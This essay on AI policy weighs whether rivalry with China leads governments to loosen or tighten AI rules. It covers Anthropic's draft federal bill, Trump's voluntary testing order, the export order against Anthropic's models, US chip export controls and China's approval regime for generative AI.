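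The political commentator Dave Karpf is skeptical for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed to slow everyone down. A slowdown can protect the leader. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and every large developer has to wait 75 days between models. Anthropic keeps about the same lead and has less reason to fear being suddenly overtaken. But if only the most advanced model has to wait, the rival can use those 75 days to catch up. A legislature captured by Anthropic would have little reason to pass that second kind of law.

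Self-interest doesn't explain the employees' behavior well either. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those who want to stop are probably not trying to protect their company's market share, since they want it to stop making its main product.

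### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft law, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, is a good test of the two readings. A draft law reveals more than speeches and essays, which commit a company to very little, because the company has to decide who must do what and who can stop them.

The draft would have added new duties to federal law, including a requirement that developers let outside evaluators assess their models and practices for catastrophic risk. SB 53, by comparison, lets each developer write its own safety framework. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, mostly criticizes the draft but praises its provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

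But evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The FRONTIER Act, the rival bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, includes standards or licensing for evaluators.

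The power to block a model was also narrow. The government would have to show an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). It would have to convince a federal court, which would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. By Amodei's own account, the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the next incident would be enormously worse.

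In exchange, the draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, and both bills spare state laws on child safety. Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than under existing law.

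It is unclear whether this override would have relaxed the rules. The draft was stricter on outside evaluation than California's law but weaker on stopping a model. Over time it would probably have become weaker overall, because states could no longer add frontier safety requirements and only Congress, not the Commerce Department, could update the federal ones.

The draft also fits badly with Anthropic's position in June, when it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Cimino replied that the company still held this view, that the damage threshold came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He added that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were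 too new to be in the draft.

Mowshowitz did not accept this. He argued that regulators can already act quickly on dangers such as unsafe workplaces, which do ordinary amounts of damage, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Hashim offers a more sympathetic explanation, that Anthropic was trying to protect itself because the executive branch had already targeted it, but still thinks business interests were the stronger motive.

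The draft suggests a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. He expects large developers to ask for rules so demanding that small companies can't afford them. Anthropic's critics found that the draft's rules would be easy for a large developer to satisfy and would displace stricter ones. This is much closer to the critics' original complaint about companies, and the draft came from the developer that had done the most to ask for regulation.

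Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. That would reverse much of the draft's preemption. Criticism from safety advocates seems to have changed the company's stated position, though a revised bill would be better evidence of a change than the essay.

### Requests that governments ignored

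If companies were the main source of pressure on governments, their change of position should have changed policy, but by early December 2026 it had not. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, although the developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials had begun to see AI company leaders as a political liability.

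This counts against the idea that officials simply do what the industry tells them, but it doesn't clear the companies of responsibility for the earlier loosening. They spent years telling officials that regulation would help China, and an official who came to believe it has no obvious reason to stop because Amodei is now worried. Eleven weeks is also a short time to pass a law, while a president can revoke an order in a day. So companies may find it much easier to get rules removed than to get them restored.

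Cimino said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't constrain state or federal regulation. If so, Anthropic included preemption in its draft partly because the bill could not pass without it, and some of the pressure to loosen rules came from legislators. But Cimino was defending an unpopular bill and had good reason to put some of the blame on Congress.

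## The case that rivalry leads governments to tighten control

Fear of losing to China can also push a government toward stricter rules. Once officials believe a technology could decide a war, they tend to license it, test it, restrict its export and guard it against theft, as the United States did with satellites and encryption.

A developer earns more by selling a powerful model to more customers, and it suffers only part of the harm if one of them is a foreign army. The government therefore wants to decide who gets the model. It can't decide sensibly without knowing what the model can do, so it also has a reason to test it. The government has more reason to do both as a rival country catches up, so on this view the AI race should produce more regulation.

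In early 2025, soon after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the law firm Steptoe warned clients not to mistake the administration's dislike of "AI safety" for a retreat from all AI regulation, because rules aimed at China would probably get stronger. Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, but in the same speech he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to "close pathways to adversaries".

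### Protecting the public and denying a rival

Some AI rules, such as required safety tests before release, protect the public from the technology. Others, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to China, deny the technology to a rival. A government can loosen the first kind and tighten the second at the same time, both to stay ahead.

Stricter export rules are weak evidence against the claim that governments loosen regulation to win, because people who make that claim are usually worried about protective rules. But they have to limit the claim to those rules, since a government that keeps adding export controls is not relaxing AI rules in general.

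Denial rules also show how much cost a government will impose on its own companies. American companies accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 percent, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Most of the chips Washington keeps out of China are therefore probably lost sales for an American company. But American AI developers may benefit, because their Chinese competitors get less computing power. Restricting chip sales therefore doesn't show that a government would slow down its own developers.

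A few rules protect both the public and national security. For example, testing whether a model can break into computer systems protects hospitals and banks as well as military networks. The two predictions differ on these tests. If rivalry leads governments to tighten control, they should eventually make the tests compulsory, while a government that loosens rules to win should avoid them.

### Mythos

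In the spring of 2026, American officials had to decide what to do about a model of this kind, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Klare (2026) explains in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Mythos is highly proficient at finding flaws in existing computer code. It can help defenders repair those flaws or help attackers use them to break in. The most dangerous flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

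Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos. According to Klare, experts soon realized that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would shortly have them. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, wrote that Beijing might be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped. Banks were also worried, according to Scripps News' *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge*.

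### The order that Trump canceled

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order, which dealt mostly with the government's own defenses. It called for stronger federal networks, more cybersecurity staff and a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

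Testing under the draft was voluntary. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency would define with a secret benchmark. The developer could then give the government access up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find and fix the flaws the model exposed. The draft stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

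The White House called off the ceremony about three hbefore it was due to start, when some executives were already on flights. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead.

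Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast race, because a developer that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. They also doubted that CAISI, the federal testing office, could keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. They still thought the order was worth signing, warning that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared and would probably overreach.

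The president's supporters were divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly in a faction that wanted the order signed. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

### The order that Trump signed

Trump approved a revised text on the night of June 1 and signed it the next day without a ceremony. Two officials told WIRED that aides had cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 and made few other substantive changes (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*).

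The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary program. The order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. If those partners get the model well before the public does, the government could see it more than a month before public release. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as the last month before public release.

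Trump kept the clause that denies agencies any authority under the testing section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

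Four days later Trump signed a memorandum on national security uses of AI. It requires rigorous testing of the AI systems that the military and intelligence agencies use, and it lets the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Klare sees the order and the memorandum together as a turn toward caution. The testing requirement applies to the agencies, though, so a developer that doesn't sell to them can ignore it.

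Both sides can use this episode. An appeal to the race with China stopped a testing program within hours, and the program returned with a third of the original time. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, expects opponents to use the same argument against any stronger rule, although China tests models before release and has largely caught up anyway. But Trump, who had revoked Biden's testing requirement on his first day in office, set up his own testing program once a model looked dangerous enough. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

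The argument about China seems to have affected how long the tests would last more than whether they would happen. It delayed the order by only twelve days.

Rivalry may also explain neither the cancellation nor the signing. One source told reporters that Trump canceled the first version because he "just hates regulation". A country with no rival would still want to fix security flaws in its hospitals' software before criminals found them. In his order, Trump tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, whoever they work for.

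### An export order against an American model

On June 12, ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a much harsher step, ordering Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

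Another company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services would use the models.

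Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks itself and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, according to a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

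For 18 days, a government that says it is racing China kept two of its country's most powerful models off the market, at home and abroad. This is the best single piece of evidence that rivalry can tighten control, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments always want their developers to move faster. The government's reasons involved both denial and protection. Lutnick's legal reason was foreign spies, while the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

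This case calls for caution for two reasons. First, the administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. If it had acted only on the danger, it would have restricted those models too. Second, the controls ended quickly. Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If so, concern for the industry's position shortened a restriction that fear of China had helped produce.

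### Chip exports in both directions

Export controls on chips are the longest-running test of this prediction. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them to limit China's ability to build frontier AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this long-term trend clear, though it has come "in fits and starts".

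One of the Trump administration's early moves loosened controls. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and put new controls on some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

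On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, the company's second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. On January 13, 2026, BIS changed its policy to match, from a presumption that it would refuse such sales to case-by-case review. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026) lists conditions that include outside testing of the chips, security reviews of the buyers and a cap tied to the volume of American sales. Critics warned that the chips could still help China's military.

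Neither prediction explains the H200 sales well. Rivalry should have led the government to keep its best chips from China. A government loosening rules to win the race would be trying to help its own AI developers, but these sales give their Chinese competitors more computing power. The sales make more sense as a way to earn money for Nvidia and the Treasury. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had outsized influence on the White House's approach to China, according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

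BIS said the sales would "strengthen national security". Officials have used the same phrase for nearly every restriction on chips, so it is little help in predicting whether a government will tighten or loosen controls.

On January 12, the day before BIS eased the H200 rule, the House of Representatives voted to tighten chip controls. It passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill addressed a gap in the controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent one over the internet from a data center in a country such as Malaysia, because BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

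#### The November limits on remote access

BIS restricted these rentals with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H200 chips at roughly 15,800 units each. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

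The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt.

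BIS used the same rule to tighten China's access to chips and to formally remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unused control on model weights.

Rivalry with China had not suddenly grown in November, so something else must explain the timing. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that the scandal had emboldened China hawks in Congress. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau explained that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered the rule and drafted it themselves. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. It looks as if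 the security officials had been ready to tighten controls for some time and the scandal weakened their main opponent.

On the day the rule took effect, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI. He apparently doesn't count export controls as regulation, which is roughly what Steptoe had predicted.

### Why testing is voluntary and export rules bind

A company needs a license to ship advanced chips to a Malaysian firm, but an American developer can still legally refuse to let the government test its model for dangerous cyber skills. Anyone who thinks security fears lead to tighter control has to explain this difference.

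Part of the explanation is legal. Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it has never set up a licensing system for releasing AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can immediately require a single company to get an export license by sending it an "is informed" letter, without public comment. It sent one to Anthropic in June and had often sent them to chip companies before that.

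But the administration was willing to stretch its legal powers when it wanted to. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House had passed its remote access bill on the assumption that BIS needed new authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June order, partly on these grounds. If Trump was prepared to take that legal risk, he could at least have asked Congress for mandatory testing. Instead, he signed an order that disclaimed it.

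The burden on American developers probably matters more. A compulsory 30-day test would delay every frontier developer in the country and give Chinese developers an extra month, while an export rule mainly delays the Chinese. If this is why testing is voluntary, fear of losing the race keeps protective rules weak, as the original claim predicts, and only the rules that deny technology to rivals get stronger.

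A defender of the security argument could reply that testing is less voluntary than it looks. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Developers now know that if they refuse a similar request, Commerce can send them a letter too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that the June letter was the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed, with even less process.

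This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a rule. Officials can apply it to a company they dislike and spare one they favor, and they can drop it without explanation. It may also discourage testing. When members of Congress asked the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, what analysis was behind the letter to Anthropic, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global. CAISI depends on developers to share their models voluntarily, and they have less reason to do so if its findings can get a model pulled.

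Compulsory testing may come later, perhaps after a serious attack, but there was little sign of it in the months after the order. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in August the White House went over its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but had no plans to publish it. Companies could still choose whether to take part.

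## The case for loosening rules in order to win

Officials who want to keep testing voluntary argue that the United States has a small lead over China, that compulsory rules would use it up, and that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than lightly regulated American models. If they are right, relaxing AI rules is a sensible trade. But governments may relax the rules even if the argument is wrong, just as the United States once built missiles to close a gap that didn't exist.

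### A lead of six to nine months

David Sacks briefly made the case on television on June 8, 2026, six days after Trump signed the voluntary testing order. He put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he thought the country could lose the race if it set up "an FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it.

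Sacks doesn't oppose every rule. In the same interview, he said that Anthropic's Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon and that the government should act if there was evidence of a problem. But he saw very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe and feared that a "moral panic" would hand the technology to China.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar argument when he announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Abiri quotes him as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

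The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, the equivalent of 355 engineers working for a year, complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the same law required. However, the Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest online platforms, so these examples are weak evidence of how burdensome an AI safety test would be. The 355 engineers are also a small share of Meta's tens of thousands of employees.

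The last part of the case is about what China would do with a lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the testing order, but he nevertheless said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that American-led AI had to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Chinese Communist Party. Abiri connects this belief to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued in the 1960s that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. Someone who accepts this argument could agree that safety rules prevent accidents and still oppose any that might put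 China ahead.

### Does a month of testing cost a month of lead?

The case for loosening rules depends on the premise that domestic rules would make a country lose its lead. If the rules have almost no effect on the lead, the country can keep both.

A testing requirement shrinks a country's lead more if it delays the start of the next model than if it only delays releases. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and finish a major model every four months, and a law requires them to test each one for 30 days before release. If they train the next model during the test, every release comes a month later than it otherwise would, and the lead shrinks once, from seven months to six. But if the law makes them wait until the test ends to start the next model, each model takes five months instead of four, and a rival that doesn't wait will catch up after seven models, or about three years.

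Sacks's warning that every month counts is therefore a much stronger argument against a wait between models, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed in November, than against a test before release. This assumes that China doesn't adopt the same wait.

Sacks's own estimates don't show that rules have hurt the US lead much so far. In June 2025 he thought China was "maybe" three to six months behind, as CIO Dive reported. A year later he said six to nine months. Between the two estimates, California and New York both enacted laws on frontier models. Sacks could reply that New York's law wasn't yet in force and that federal policy stayed light. The estimates are also so rough that the difference may mean nothing.

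On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, which means programming what users see on a website. Sacks wrote the next day, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he blamed bans on new data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

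But no law required that approval. Trump's testing program was voluntary, and the agencies were still within the 60 days they had to design it. The government had forced two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days in June, but that hardly explains how a company in Beijing built a model that good. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American AI regulation is the reason.

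Axios interpreted Sacks's post as a warning about approval gates "that Beijing will never walk through", but China has had its own approval requirement since 2023, and Moonshot built Kimi K3 while it was in force.

### How a Chinese model reaches the public

ITIF also writes that Chinese companies face "no comparable burden at home". But Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, says China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world for the past four years.

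The most important is the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which took effect on August 15 of that year. Its main purpose is to stop models from producing content that the state censors. Before the public can use a model, the developer has to go through several steps:

1. It registers the model with the government.
2. It screens the training data for forbidden material.
3. It asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, which range from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination.
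4. It shows that the model answers at least 90 percent of them "correctly".
5. It waits for the regulators' approval.

A model that has to answer 2,000 questions can get 200 wrong and still pass. Sheehan still considers this testing requirement far more burdensome than anything in either version of Trump's testing order.

### Delay, then catch-up

At first the rules slowed Chinese companies down. Some waited several months for approval. Others looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Abiri cites an estimate that the mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. China's best models were already far behind when the regulation took effect, and Sheehan recalls that the gap looked likely to widen.

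The gap between American and Chinese AI models nearly closed in 2024. On MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On a mathematics test it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6, according to the Stanford figures that Abiri uses. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors so much that American technology stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

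Approvals also sped up. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) counts 64 generative AI services filed with the regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The regulation was in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose less steeply, from about 14 to 20.

Sheehan thinks China caught up mostly because money, talent and computing power matter far more than policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the resources to build large models. He thinks the United States regained some of its advantage in the year to June 2026 for the same reason, since American companies have much more capital and computing power.

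China's approach to regulation also helped. Officials call it "small, fast, flexible". They issue a narrow regulation on one problem, reuse its tools in the next regulation, and leave many details to technical standards that companies and researchers help write. The regulators knew little about how algorithms worked when they first met with developers in 2022. After years of designing tests and reviewing the results together, they understood the technology much better, and enforcement became quicker and more reasonable. Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation caused the catch-up or that Washington should copy Beijing.

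Chinese developers lose engineering time to government policy, but much of that policy is American. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes engineers adapting models to Chinese chips because they can't get enough of the best foreign ones.

### Why the rules may still have cost something

China's record refutes the strong form of Sacks's premise, that a country with demanding tests before release will fall out of the race. But China might have caught up sooner without the tests, and nobody knows what the companies that abandoned generative AI would have built. Ernie Bot's six-month delay equals the low end of Sacks's estimate of the American lead.

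The rules also apply only to models that the public uses, so a company could presumably continue its most important work, training its next model, while regulators questioned the last one. This kind of delay is less damaging because it shrinks a lead only once. China's experience is therefore encouraging about testing before release, but it provides little evidence about Amodei's compulsory wait between models.

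The Chinese tests also weren't mainly about the dangers that worry American safety advocates. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that OpenAI and Alibaba have quite different legal duties to test before release. California's law makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills many people, while China's rules focus on information and data. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she said the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on quick reports to the government.

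Rules against politically sensitive answers probably disrupt releases less than rules against dangerous capabilities. A developer can train a finished model to avoid politically sensitive answers. If a test shows that the model can help someone build a weapon, fixing it may take much longer, and the developer may have to cancel the release.

China was also the follower for most of this time. A follower can study published methods and download other companies' models, while the leader has to discover the next improvement itself. A rule that barely hinders a follower might therefore hinder a leader more.

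### Stricter when ahead, looser when behind

Beijing seems to have shared Sacks's belief that rules slow companies down. The Carnegie paper, which Sheehan wrote with Singer, divides the years since 2017 into four periods and finds that Chinese leaders favor growth when they think the country is technologically weak and reassert control when they think it is strong.

| Period | How China's leaders saw its AI | Economy | Policy |
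|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, perhaps ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Record fines for technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 | Softer generative AI rules, delay of a general AI law |
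| Since early 2025 | At the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Labels on AI content, closer control of leading researchers |

The third period comes closest to directly testing whether governments relax rules when they feel they are losing. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a month later the release of ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, still proposed strict rules at first. Its April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output, which was effectively impossible.

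Chinese scholars then published proposals for softer wording, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the suggestions. Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in party circles and close to Sacks's own argument.

China's weakening of its proposed rule supports the prediction that states loosen their rules when they feel behind. It also suggests that governments don't need to fear voters to do so, since Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections. But the July regulation was China's first on generative AI, so even when the government felt most vulnerable, it added a demanding, binding rule, though a weaker one than it had first proposed. Like the lower penalty in California's SB 53, this isn't relaxation in the strict sense.

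The pattern has other possible causes. Until 2025 China's confidence in its technology rose and fell with its economy, so the government may have softened the rules to create jobs when youth unemployment was above 20%. Baidu's lobbying might also explain part of the change. And the pattern is based on only four periods, which Singer and Sheehan divided after they knew what had happened.

### Chinese policy up to late 2026

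Since DeepSeek's success, China's technology has looked strong while its economy has stayed weak. This makes it easier to tell whether Beijing loosens its AI rules because it feels behind in technology or because its economy is weak. If feeling behind is the reason, we would expect Beijing to have tightened its rules since 2025. It mostly has, though with concessions to industry.

China has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. That same year, however, it dropped a comprehensive AI law from its legislative agenda in favor of pilots, standards and narrower rules, according to the business news site China Briefing. Two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

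Also in April, the government issued rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer an emotional relationship. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final rules apply to fewer products than the draft did. The draft required a person to take over when a user seemed suicidal, but the final rules require only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. The rules became stricter for children. Companies can't offer minors a virtual partner, and users under 14 need a parent's consent.

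A second April regulation may matter more for the race, because it requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before development starts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that phrase. How much this slows research will depend on standards that Chinese institutes are still writing.

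By September the Chinese regulator was warning about loss of control over AI and the use of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but not using it over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry described the change as routine and not aimed at any country.

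Chinese limits on releasing AI models abroad would deny technology to other countries, as American chip rules do, but China seems to intend to review releases more than to ban them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, explains that Beijing supports open models partly as a hedge against American chip controls.

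Enforcement also intensified during 2026, mainly for the labeling requirements and new sector-specific rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). In November officials described planned safety standards that would cover development as well as deployment, but gave no timetable.

All this fits the Carnegie pattern better than it fits the idea that a weak economy makes Beijing loosen its rules. Still, a government might add rules simply because more people use AI. The ban on virtual partners for children probably has nothing to do with the United States.

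Sacks warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", but China, America's main rival, has recently been adding rules of its own. If the pattern holds, though, China might loosen them again once it feels behind. An American government that deregulated and pulled ahead could then cause China to deregulate too.

### Abiri's answer, and the replies to it

Abiri calls this outcome "mutually assured deregulation" and argues that deregulation fails even as a national security policy. According to Abiri, its supporters promise a lasting lead, faster progress and greater security, but none of these promises is true.

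Abiri thinks the lead won't last because AI spreads too quickly. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model that matched a leading American one, while its American competitors spent roughly $100 million, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. A country that gives up safety rules for a temporary lead accepts permanent risks.

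A short lead can still be valuable, as Mythos showed. A few months' lead matters a great deal if American banks and hospitals can use a model to find and repair their software flaws before attackers have a similar one. A lead might also grow if AI speeds up the development of better AI. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive advantages. But defenders benefit only if they get the model before attackers do. A test period with early access for trusted partners is one way to arrange this, so the best argument for valuing a short lead also supports some testing.

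Abiri argues that good rules can help companies move faster. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, and they got authorization 40 percent faster than under the usual process. Firms that tested successfully also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, though investors might have preferred those firms anyway. Abiri admits that bad rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

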